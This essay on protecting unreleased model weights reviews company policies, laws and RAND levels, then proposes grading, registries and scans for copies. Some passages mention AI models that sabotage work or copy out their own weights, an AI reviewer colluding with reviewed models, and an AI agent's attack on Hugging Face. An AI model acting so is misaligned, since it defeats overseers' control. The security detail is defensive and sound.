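Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps the ASL-3 protections but restates who is out of scope only in the changelog, which repeats the 2025 exclusion. The most natural reading is that the exclusion still applies. The policy goes further on insiders in two other places.

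Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, developers across the industry show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the product, presumably including helpful-only variants, and for people modifying models without permission, presumably including unauthorised fine-tunes. Of the company frameworks described here, this comes closest to fully covering research copies, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

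The other is Anthropic's plan to keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for security threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". This would cover the researchers whom the ASL-3 footnote left out, but logging mostly detects theft rather than preventing it. The overview that lists the plan draws partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

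### What the laws require for unreleased weights

Of the legal texts, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fits research copies best. It is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its security rules cover unreleased model parameters (weights) throughout a model's lifecycle, until the developer publishes or securely deletes them, so an old checkpoint on a forgotten disk is still covered.

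The Code's security rules apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose ones. They also exempt any model weaker than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for the first checkpoints of a training run, but it should not cover a fine-tune of a strong closed model, however small.

According to Delaney and colleagues, the Code requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including models that sabotage work or copy out their own weights. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers models that a company uses only internally, because the Act does not explicitly say so, though the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory.

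The Code binds only its signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Delaney and colleagues note that developers who do not sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have substantially identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. On its face, that clause covers helpful-only variants as well as the production weights of closed models,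 which are also unreleased.

The law defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it has dangerous capabilities. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a developer that spends an hour training an adapter on top of a frontier model produces another frontier model.

Early checkpoints may not be covered. If a training run uses 2 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly, the checkpoints from the first half have used no more than 10^26, so on a literal reading they are not yet frontier models. In the previous section's example, this would exclude 50 of the 100 periodic pretraining checkpoints. The gap is tolerable because these are the weaker half, but the last of them may still be much better than anything an outsider could train.

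The larger weakness of both state laws is that they require companies to describe their security but set no standard for it. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies must state their practices and follow them, but that "there is no minimum standard for this plan". A developer could comply by describing strong protection for production servers and light protection for research clusters, then providing exactly that.

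Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A precise promise about research copies would be easier to enforce than a vague one, so cautious company lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

Other provisions apply to the use of a model rather than its storage. Developers must describe how they manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of frontier models, and must review their safeguards before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A helpful-only model that a whole safety team queries every day might count as extensively used, but a rejected fine-tune in someone's project directory would not, even though it could be just as useful to a thief.

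Developers also don't automatically have to report the theft of a research copy to the state. According to Delaney and colleagues, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers a missing checkpoint but knows of no harm so far may have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

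### What independent ratings found, and what companies have shown

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

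In the assessment, weight security falls under risk treatment, which has a median score of 21 percent and a best-of-peers score of 54 percent. Risk treatment also includes safeguards against misuse and the monitoring of whether measures work, so these scores do not measure the protection of weights alone. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, and that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic's change on insiders also narrowed a commitment, but Anthropic recorded and explained the change, so outsiders can at least dispute the reasons.

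These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. A framework could therefore earn credit for promising to secure weights even if the company never applied that promise to its research cluster. The researchers also warn that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that some scoring is subjective. Their 2025 study predates Anthropic's rewrite.

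What companies publish is particularly lacking on insider threats. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report more on these threats than is current industry practice, including how many people have each level of access. They suggest sending this part to regulators confidentially, because a public account of the defences could help a malicious employee. This is a reasonable trade-off, but the public will see little evidence about insider threats, which matter most for research copies.

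Most of the available evidence of practice comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put its ASL-3 standards into effect before it was certain that any model needed them. This is better evidence than a promise, but it is still Anthropic's own account, and the standard excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered.

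OpenAI's recent changes bear more directly on research. After the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was tightening permissions and network access across its research systems and preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and paused a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI restarted the large run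 on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's decision to pause its own research is fairly strong evidence that it takes the problem seriously. The pause also implies that those workloads had been running below the standard OpenAI now considers necessary. The stated aim was mainly to contain the models themselves, but tighter permissions and network limits should also hinder a person trying to take a copy. None of these accounts shows whether OpenAI has found and secured its older checkpoints.

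The table below shows only the written scope of each document, so a "covered" entry is not evidence that a company protects the copy in practice. It leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI because their 2025 commitments on weights are too general to sort by type of copy.

| Text | Checkpoint | Helpful-only variant | Small fine-tune or adapter | What must be true first | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
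| RAND's security levels (2024) | Covered | Covered | Covered, though the benchmarks assume very large files | The weights are critical to secure | Excluded at SL2, covered from SL3 |
| RAND's tool: inventory control | Excluded by the word "production" | Excluded | Excluded | Nothing | Not addressed |
| RAND's tool: other controls for weights | Covered | Covered | Covered | Nothing | Not addressed |
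| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard (2025) | Covered | Covered, at the level of its parent model | Covered, but one fine-tune triggers no new assessment | The model reaches a weapons or AI research threshold, or Anthropic cannot rule this out | Excluded if they have or can request access to systems that process weights |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Not addressed by name | Not addressed by name, except through the industry recommendations on internal tools | Not addressed by name | The model reaches a weapons threshold | Not addressed in the ASL-3 promise; covered by planned log analysis and by the industry recommendations |
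| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Covered at the Critical level | Not addressed by name | Not addressed by name | The model reaches the High or Critical level | Covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered, unless weaker than a downloadable model | Covered | Covered | The model poses systemic risk and the developer has signed | Covered |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Covered once training passes 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered if the base model is | The developer is large and the model passes the compute threshold | Covered, but the developer chooses the measures |

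## Assigning a level of protection to each copy

Most of these rules leave the developer to decide how dangerous each copy is. A practical way to do that is to grade each copy by the lowest of RAND's five security levels that would protect it adequately. A copy graded SL3, for example, belongs only on systems that meet SL3 or higher.

Each copy's level of protection should depend on the harm its theft would cause. *Sensitive Data and Processing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, similarly recommends that any organisation agree on a single scale of impact, then rate its data by the likely consequences of a compromise. Rating model weights requires more specific questions, because two files of the same size and format can contain models with very different capabilities.

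### What to ask about a copy

A developer should ask what the copy can do, whether its refusals are intact, whether anyone trained it to do harm, and what it would reveal about an unreleased model. The copy gets the highest level of protection that any of the answers justifies. Averaging the answers would be misleading, because any one of them can be enough reason to steal the copy.

A copy's capability usually matters most in deciding how well to protect it. It makes sense to compare the copy with the best model that anyone can download, because a thief gains little from a weaker one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* instead compares internal models with the company's leading public model. It proposes a stronger default standard for those that pose more risk, with protection against at least RAND's fourth class of attacker. This identifies copies that need more protection than the product,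 but it works only if the product's own level of protection is right. If the product's weights are closed, a thief still gains a lot from a copy with the same abilities.

Missing refusals matter less to a thief than to an insider, so they should mainly affect who may send prompts to the copy. Two OpenAI models for vetted cyber defenders illustrate why a developer should consider refusals and capability separately. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 Cyber to improve its hacking ability and loosened its restrictions. It trained GPT-5.5 Cyber mainly to be more permissive, without intending a significant gain in ability. A model like GPT-5.4 Cyber needs new capability tests, while one like GPT-5.5 Cyber could probably keep its parent's grade, with tighter rules on who uses it.

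Researchers deliberately train harmful models for two purposes. One is to find out how dangerous a model could become, by fine-tuning it on hazardous data, such as biological data. The resulting model can be more capable than its parent and may need a higher grade. The other is safety research on deliberately misbehaving models, known as "model organisms". These may have no new abilities, so a thief would gain little extra from them. The greater danger is what they might do while running, which is why the commentary also covers which internal systems a model can reach. Developers should cut model organisms off from those systems, whatever their storage grade.

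Finally, a weak copy can still reveal secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND report, that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. An early checkpoint of an unreleased model might expose a new architecture long before the model can do anything useful. Such secrets lose value as rivals discover the same technique or a better one replaces it, so a level of protection assigned only to keep them secret should have a review date.

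### Why a copy should start with its parent's grade

The procedure needs a default grade for untested copies. The safest default is for a new copy to have its parent's grade from the moment it is saved until someone shows that the grade should be lower. Without this rule, a variant that only a small safety team uses might never get a grade. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that companies may never evaluate such variants, because nobody plans to release them.

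The default also saves work. In the earlier example, 55 of the 205 complete copies are caches, evaluation copies and backups. These normally differ from their source only in format or location, so they can share their source's grade without any test.

Two kinds of copy need a more specific rule:

- A checkpoint exists before the finished model, so it has no parent to inherit from. The developer has to forecast the finished model's grade and apply it to every checkpoint in the run, then correct it when the results are in. OpenAI already does something similar at its Critical level, where extra safeguards apply to models that have reached that level "or are forecasted to reach" it.
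- A merged model has more than one parent, so it should take the highest of their grades. The developer should grade an adapter by testing it together with its base.

A variant that inherits its parent model's grade can also be graded too low. *Closing the AI Security Gap* observes that Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 appears to group variants under their parent model's name. This is a reasonable default, but it would hide a variant that had become more dangerous than its parent. Developers should therefore reassess a model after training it on hazardous data or deliberately improving a skill such as hacking, before anyone copies it elsewhere.

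Before lowering a copy's grade, someone should run the parent's dangerous-capability tests on it, after removing any refusals and giving it the modest extra training that a thief could carry out. Otherwise the tests may badly underestimate what the copy can do. A pretrained checkpoint can fail because it has not yet learned to follow instructions, which a thief could teach it to do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a similar distinction between a model's actual risk, with its existing safeguards, training data and access, and its potential risk if someone changes them.

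Before a copy moves to a lower level of protection, it should score below a downloadable model in every dangerous area, since a low average could hide one strong skill. The developer must also check that the weights reveal nothing valuable. A file's age, name or lack of use is not evidence of either. Someone other than the researcher who wants the lower level should approve the change and record the evidence.

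*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends automating the first review of each model, possibly with AI, but warns that an AI reviewer might collude with the models it reviews. Developers could limit that risk by letting the software raise grades and flag doubtful cases, but allowing only a person to lower a grade.

### SenL, a scheme for labels and the rules behind them

A grade is useful only if it determines how people handle the copy. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the SL5 standard, has a scheme for this called Sensitivity Levels, or SenL. On the forum Hacker News, the user luiscosio, probably the Luis Cosio who co-wrote the standard, describes it as a clearance system for AI assets. Staff label each asset, such as weights, training data or test sets, by sensitivity. The label determines who can access it, where it can run, what logging it needs, and which monitoring or two-person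 rules apply.

The published standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes SenL differently. The five labels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, apply to staff positions, according to how much access each one has to sensitive models and infrastructure. The models themselves have only one dividing line. A "covered model" is one that passes the capability thresholds at which the developer has decided that SL5 is necessary. The standard then sets rules of all the kinds the forum post mentions:

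- **Access:** SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 for the custodians of weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the top two tiers add interviews with the person and their references.
- **Location:** Covered models stay in isolated groups of machines called weight enclaves, each within a single facility.
- **Logging and monitoring:** Checks range from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits in the lowest tiers to intensive monitoring of system use in the highest.
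- **Two-person approval:** Operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

The time between screenings falls only from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5, so the tiers differ mainly in how deeply the company investigates and monitors people. The SenL proposal acknowledges that private companies can investigate their staff only so far and may need government help. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* presents SenL as one of two routes still in development, the other being a formal partnership that relies on government investigators.

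For research copies, labels on positions are not enough. The line around covered models would separate a finished SL5 model from a weak early checkpoint, but developers would still need to decide how to treat the copies below it. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Data Security Levels* takes a simpler approach. It labels the data itself from 0 to 5+, and the label determines how people store and share it. A developer could combine the two approaches by assigning a security level to every copy and a SenL-style tier to every position, then deciding which tiers may handle which levels.

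Another user told luiscosio that securing a model's weights achieves little because attackers always have indirect access to the model through its answers. He replied that this is why some of the work is now on very narrow, monitored channels for querying future models. The objection matters much less for research copies, because outsiders normally can't query them.

### Five copies of one model

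Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example is unreleased, and the developer forecasts that the finished version will need SL3. The test results below are invented to illustrate the procedure.

| Copy | Starting grade | What the developer finds | Final grade | Extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from step 10,000 of 50,000 | SL3 | Weaker than a downloadable model in every dangerous area, but its weights reveal a new architecture | SL2 | Review when the architecture is no longer secret |
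| Final base model | SL3 | Tests confirm the forecast | SL3 | None |
| Helpful-only variant | SL3 | Same abilities as the version with refusals | SL3 | Only named staff may send it prompts |
| Adapter trained on virology data | SL3 | With the base model, it gives much more help with biological weapons | SL4 | Any machine that holds both must meet SL4 |
| Four-bit compressed copy | SL3 | Slightly less accurate, with most dangerous abilities intact | SL3 | Stricter egress limit |

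Only the early checkpoint's grade falls. Ability generally grows during training, so this test could also justify lowering the grades of the 19 checkpoints before it, though the developer should leave some margin because progress is uneven. If the model did not use a secret architecture, all twenty might need only SL1.

The final base model keeps its storage grade even though it has no refusals and follows instructions badly, because it contains most of what the developer paid for in training and a thief could do the rest. The helpful-only variant has the same grade for the same reason. *Closing the AI Security Gap* would probably assign it SL4, but its added risk comes mainly from insiders who can query it but cannot copy it, so limiting who can query it addresses that risk more directly.

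A thief needs both the adapter and the base model, so keeping the adapter at SL4 protects the combination even if the base stays at SL3. This works only if the thief could not easily repeat the adapter's training. If the virology data is public and the training is cheap, stealing the base model is nearly as useful as stealing both. The base model would then need SL4 too, as would every copy that inherits from it, which is almost the whole inventory.

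A developer may not have any SL4 storage. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure (allowing only approved programs to run) and with limits on outgoing data that fall somewhat short of SL4. A company without a full SL4 environment could train the adapter on an isolated machine and delete the adapter after the test, or decide not to train it.

The compressed copy keeps its grade because it has lost little of its ability, but it needs a stricter egress limit because it is a quarter of the size.

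### Whether every copy should have production-grade protection

A developer could avoid most of this work by protecting every copy at least as well as the production weights. Nobody would have to run tests to justify a lower grade, argue about the results or risk getting them wrong, and attackers would not find a copy with weaker defences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* leans this way, recommending that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong access and integrity controls. Copies such as the virology adapter would still need more protection than the production weights.

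Early checkpoints are weak models, so strong protection against theft would be wasteful, but an attacker could still tamper with them. The Foundation for American Innovation lists this kind of tampering, called checkpoint poisoning, among the incidents that operators should prepare for. If a run restarts from a poisoned checkpoint, the damage could reach the finished model. The newest checkpoint therefore needs strong protection against changes, however weak the model is. Old checkpoints matter less, and deleting them usually takes less work than protecting or grading them.

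A more serious objection is that strict protection would hinder research. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves and require all code there to be tested and cryptographically signed. This would be a heavy burden on people who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to its weights and often work by trial and error. The standard therefore lets researchers experiment more freely outside the enclaves.

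Security should disrupt work less at SL3, partly because weights sit in files that a company can gather in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research ideas to interfere more with daily work than protecting weights, because ideas spread through conversations and documents. A company would still need evidence about lost productivity to judge whether the disruption from strict rules for weights is acceptable. It can at least reduce that disruption by using small or openly available models for experiments that don't need the closed one.

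Staff may also evade rules they find excessive. A researcher who waits two days for permission to use a harmless checkpoint has a reason to keep a private copy next time. That copy would probably be outside the inventory, which makes it more dangerous than a known copy at a slightly lower grade. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff regularly about how security affects their work and designing controls around what they need.

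This is a good argument for quick approvals and a way to challenge a grade, but a weaker one for starting with low grades, because some people will find any restriction excessive. The inheritance rule is a reasonable compromise. Every copy starts with at least the protection its parent needs, and a researcher who thinks this is too strict can ask for a test. The company has to answer these requests quickly, or people will go back to making private copies.

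## Keeping a registry of every copy

Someone who comes across a file needs to be able to look up its grade. A model registry is a catalogue of models and their versions that records where each copy is, where it came from and who may use it. Many machine-learning platforms already include one, mainly so that teams can find the right version of a model to deploy. To protect research copies, the registry needs a few more fields and must also cover files that nobody plans to deploy.

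### What an entry contains and how software creates it

The table shows a possible entry for the helpful-only variant from the previous section. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | T1-helpful-003 | Stays the same if someone renames or moves the files |
| Cryptographic hash | A string of 64 characters | Shows whether another file is an exact copy |
| Parent model | T1-pretrain-50000 | Supplies the starting grade, and leads to every descendant if the parent proves more dangerous than expected |
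| Grade | SL3, inherited | Determines which systems may hold the copy |
| Owner | A named researcher, with the team as backup | Gives the security team someone to ask, even after the researcher leaves |
| Storage location | Research store, project 14, 512 files | Lets a search confirm that the copy is where it should be |
| Permitted users | Six named members of the safety team | Supports regular reviews of access |
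| Last read | September 2, by an evaluation job | Helps identify copies to delete |

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from the entire contents of a file. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. The software hashes each piece of a checkpoint, lists the results in a small file called a manifest, and hashes the manifest, so the registry needs only that last hash for the whole copy.

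Hashes also reveal tampering, such as the checkpoint poisoning described earlier. RAND's list of controls includes verifying the integrity of weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. An attacker who can change both a file and its registry entry could replace the old hash. If the registry signs each entry with a key stored on another system, the attacker would need that key as well.

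Researchers will forget to fill in forms, so the software that saves a file should create the entry, in steps like these:

1. The job asks the storage service for a place to save. It supplies its own identity and the identifier of the model it loaded at the start.
2. The service opens a provisional entry. It takes the owner from the account that started the job, and the grade from the entry of the loaded model.
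3. Each GPU writes its piece of the checkpoint and calculates the hash at the same time, so nothing has to read 2 TB back from disk.
4. The job sends the manifest. The service checks that every piece has arrived and marks the entry complete.

If the job crashes halfway, the provisional entry remains and points to the partial files, which a clean-up program can then delete.

The service should create a registry entry before the job saves a checkpoint, not at the end of the run. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running models, a tuned model appears in the registry once tuning is complete, according to *ModeLeak*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. This suits a customer who wants to deploy the tuned model, but a security team also needs entries for any checkpoints saved during the run, including those from runs that never finish.

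### RAND's rules for SL2 and SL3

None of these steps happens when a researcher copies a directory by hand. RAND allows for this at SL2, where a company might have several untracked copies, for instance because researchers moved weights to another server to use them. The SL2 requirements still apply to all of these copies. Weights must be encrypted, stay on servers with access control, and never become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". The company can either prevent copies that break these requirements or regularly search its network for them.

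The SL2 rule therefore concerns how well a copy is protected more than whether anyone has listed it. An unregistered fine-tune on a well-protected server could comply. RAND also doesn't define "regularly", so a company that searched for copies once a year could claim to meet the rule while a badly protected copy sat on a shared disk for eleven months.

At SL3, RAND requires weights to be kept in a small number of centrally managed locations. There may be separate copies for training, research and production, but employees and researchers "cannot simply make an additional copy". Deliberately making a full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The company must also record the copy and decide in advance how many to allow, so the registry entry should exist before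 the copy is made.

RAND's examples of such copying are rare events, and the rule is hard to apply literally to training because no executive could approve each of the 100 pretraining checkpoints in the earlier example. Instead, the approvers could agree to a run's storage location and maximum number of checkpoints before it starts. When the run reaches the limit, the software can delete the oldest checkpoint before saving another.

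RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures should be slightly stricter and others slightly looser.

### A catalogue or a gateway

A registry that only describes copies can serve as a catalogue for SL2, provided the company also searches its network. But the registry lists the permitted users, while the storage system controls who can open the files. When a researcher changes teams, someone may remove their name from the registry entry but forget to remove their account from the shared disk. Anyone with access to the disk can also read or copy the weights without the registry recording it.

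The alternative is a gateway, a registry that every read must go through. Only the registry service can open the storage. A job requests a model by its identifier, and the service checks the user's permission and whether the machine meets the model's grade. If both checks pass, it either sends the weights or issues a short-lived credential for those files. The "last read" field becomes reliable because nobody can read the registered copy any other way.

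A gateway fits SL3 better, but it makes research depend on a single service. If 30 servers each load the 2 TB model, the service has to deliver 60 TB, so a large developer would probably prefer to issue credentials. If the service fails, a crashed training run can't reload its last checkpoint. Engineers will want a direct route to the disks for such emergencies, and that route would undo the protection if it stayed open. RAND similarly warns that people might avoid the approvals required for code that affects security by opening files directly instead of using the standard tools.

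The gateway also can't control what a job does with the weights once it has them. A researcher with permission to read a model can save it somewhere else, unless the machine prevents that.

### Security flaws in registry software

A single missing permission check in a gateway can expose every model behind it. MLflow, a widely used open-source program for tracking experiments and storing the resulting models, had two such flaws in 2026.

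The first flaw, published in April, was in the route for downloading saved model files and let users retrieve files from experiments they had no permission to see, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute. It affected versions up to 3.10.1, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026), a record in an open database of software flaws, links to a fix. INCIBE rates the severity as medium, but that is a general score. For a company whose saved files include a frontier model, unauthorised downloading is about as serious as a registry flaw can be.

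The second flaw, published in May, affected MLflow servers that handle model files on behalf of users. The server did not check permissions on one type of upload, so an attacker could overwrite other people's models. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* rates the flaw critical because a planted model could run the attacker's code when someone loaded it. The record lists the flaw as fixed in version 3.10.0 but also lists a development build of 3.10.1 as affected. A release later than 3.10.1 should avoid both flaws.

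In November 2024, Unit 42 reported that deploying one malicious model in a Vertex AI project could let an attacker steal all the project's other fine-tuned models, including adapters. The researchers demonstrated this on their own test project. A second flaw gave custom training jobs unauthorised access to all the project's data services. Google fixed both flaws, but keeping many models within reach of one account is still risky, so developers should keep copies with different grades in separate projects.

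A flaw reported in June 2026 could create a copy outside the owner's control. If the user did not name the temporary storage, Google's software for uploading models chose a predictable name and did not check who owned the storage. An outsider who claimed the name first would receive the victim's model, as Unit 42 explained. The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Google fixed the flaw in version 1.148.0, and Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. A registry should therefore verify which account owns a storage location as well as its name.

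Unit 42 also showed how an attacker could use an AI agent on Vertex AI to compromise a customer's whole cloud environment. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain how the platform uses accounts and agents, but customers still have to check their own permissions.

Companies can also keep models in private repositories on Hugging Face. The July 2026 breach there apparently did not expose any private models. The security writer Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that five datasets were the only customer content accessed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published while the company was still assessing the damage, had said only that there was no evidence of tampering with public models.

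Large developers may well use their own registry software, and outsiders would rarely hear about its flaws. The developers should test it at least as hard as researchers test MLflow and Vertex AI.

### Searching for copies outside the registry

With any registry, a developer also needs to search its storage for copies that people or software saved outside the registry. A search program goes through the files on each machine and checks their format, size and hash.

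Many model files have a recognisable structure, whatever their names. A file in safetensors, a common format for weights, starts with a header that lists each matrix with its dimensions and number format. A scanning program can compare these dimensions with those of registered models. This is also the most practical way to find adapters, because the longer sides of their thin matrices match the dimensions of the base model.

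A size check can find large copies in formats the program does not recognise. It has to add up the files in each directory to catch checkpoints saved in pieces, and it needs a low threshold. RAND advises companies that limit outgoing data to assume a thief would take only four bits of each weight, and notes that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. For the trillion-parameter model, a quarter of a four-bit copy is 125 GB. A search for only files near 2 TB would miss it, while a 100 GB threshold would catch it along with many ordinary datasets.

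**Hash.** A matching hash confirms that a file is an exact copy of a registered one. Hashing is slow because the program has to read every byte. Reading the 408 TB of weights in the earlier example at 1 GB per second would take almost five days, or a little over two hours if 50 machines shared the work. It makes sense to check format and size first and hash only the likely files.

| What someone did to the copy | Format check | Size check | Hash check |
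|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed or moved it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Split it into arbitrary pieces | Finds only the piece with the header | Finds it if the pieces stay together | Misses it |
| Converted it to another model format | Finds it if the program knows the format | Finds it | Misses it |
| Compressed it to four bits | Usually finds it | Finds it if the threshold is low enough | Misses it |
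| Put it in an encrypted archive | Misses it | Flags a large file with unknown contents | Misses it |

A developer can close some of these gaps by hashing each matrix separately, which still works after a conversion that leaves the numbers unchanged. If the numbers have changed, the program can compare a few thousand weights from a suspicious file with those in the same positions in registered models. Four-bit compression and light fine-tuning should leave most of the weights close to the originals.

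Encryption is harder to deal with, partly because RAND requires it. The search program may be unable to read a copy that complies with SL2 unless it has access to the right key. However, RAND also requires companies to keep all keys in a key management system, which provides a second inventory. If each model has its own key, a key without a registry entry indicates an unregistered copy.

Periodic searches for copies are much better at finding careless copies than deliberate theft. An insider can make a copy the day after a search, move it out and delete it before the next one. Searches also miss copies on machines that are switched off, in offline backups, and on laptops or partners' systems they can't reach.

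### Comparing the registry with the search

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has 205 complete copies. Its training and fine-tuning software registers everything it saves, but the scripts that convert checkpoints for testing and the software that caches models on servers do not. The registry has entries for 155 of the 205 copies, plus three for old checkpoints that someone deleted by hand. A search returns 198 results.

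| Group | In the registry | Found by the search | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in their registered locations | 150 | 150 | Nothing |
| Backups in an offline archive | 5 | 0 | Check the archive separately |
| Checkpoints that someone deleted | 3 | 0 | Confirm the deletion and update the entries |
| Caches on GPU servers | 0 | 26 | Delete them, or register them with an expiry date |
| Converted copies for evaluation | 0 | 18 | Trace each to its parent, then register or delete it |
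| Downloaded open-weight models of similar size | 0 | 3 | Dismiss them |
| Decoy weights | 0 | 1 | Leave them in place |
| **Total** | **158** | **198** | |

The search has found 44 unregistered copies of the developer's model, although the totals differ by 40. Comparing totals alone would also hide the three outdated entries, so the two lists have to be matched one entry at a time.

A decoy is a fake copy of a model on a server that no employee should access, and opening it sets off an alarm. RAND includes decoys at security level 3 (SL3), though it notes that many experts consider them ineffective. Most employees are not supposed to know about the decoys, so the developer can't list them in a registry that researchers can browse. Whoever checks the registry against the copies found on the servers needs a private record of the decoys, and should expect the search to set off the alarm.

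After this work the developer knows about 199 of its 205 copies, though in practice it doesn't know that the total is 205. It missed four caches on servers that were switched off during the search and two evaluation copies in compressed archives.

The developer can estimate the total number of copies from how well the search found the ones it already knew about. The search found 150 of the 155 registered copies that still exist, or about 97 percent. If it was equally good at finding unregistered copies, the 44 it found imply that about 45 exist, for a total of roughly 200. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. Here the estimate is too low and is better treated as a minimum, because the search is worse at finding caches and converted files than copies stored where they belong.

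Other records offer a more direct way to find the six missing copies. The cluster's job scheduler lists 20 conversions, but the search found only 18 converted copies. The access logs for the weights show that 30 servers loaded the model, but the search found caches on only 26. These logs would also help find a copy that a researcher made by hand, since reading the original is logged even if no scheduled job was involved.

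The developer should first fix the discrepancies that could cause the most harm. An SL3 model cached on a server that already meets SL3 can wait for a clean-up program, but a converted copy of it on an SL1 test machine needs attention the same day. Each unregistered copy also shows where automatic registration failed. If the conversion script registered its output, all 20 evaluation copies would appear in the next comparison without anyone searching for them.

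When someone deletes a copy, the registry should keep the entry and mark it as deleted, which helps show when the EU Code's security rules stopped applying to that copy. If a later search finds a file with the same hash, someone has restored the copy from a backup or kept an unregistered one.

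## Limiting access to those who need it

A registry can show who may read each copy of a model, and that list probably includes people who do not need access. The usual remedy is a need-to-know rule, which gives people access only to what their current work requires. Being senior, curious or a former member of the team is not a sufficient reason for access.

Each additional person with read access gives an attacker another potential target. RAND describes how an outsider can bribe employees, threaten them or their families, or convince them that a favour is legitimate. An attacker might begin with a small request, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the employee unless they continue. Capable states may also train people to be strong job candidates years before choosing a company to target. None of these methods requires a software flaw. Limiting access reduces the risk but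 won't stop an attacker who recruits someone who still has it.

### Groups, separate storage and temporary access

Permissions are easier to manage if they belong to project groups instead of individuals. The group for a virology evaluation, for example, can read the helpful-only variant and the adapter under test. Researchers gain access when they join the project and lose it when they leave. But if someone adds "all research staff" to the group to share a document, everyone in research can read the model too. Groups that can read weights should therefore be separate from those for documents and mailing lists, and the software should prevent anyone from putting one group inside another.

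Each project also needs its own storage, with its own permissions and encryption key, so that a wrong setting exposes only that project. On a shared disk, one wrong setting on a top-level folder can expose every project beneath it. If several projects use the same 2 TB base model, the developer can keep a single copy in its own store and give each group read access.

Even group members don't need access all the time. With standing access, an attacker who takes over an account can open the weights immediately, even if the owner last did so a year ago. The registry can instead grant access for a single task. A researcher requests a particular copy and names the task, and the registry issues a credential for those files that expires after one working day. A six-week training run can't stop every evening for a new credential, so the job scheduler should renew the job's own permission until the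 run ends.

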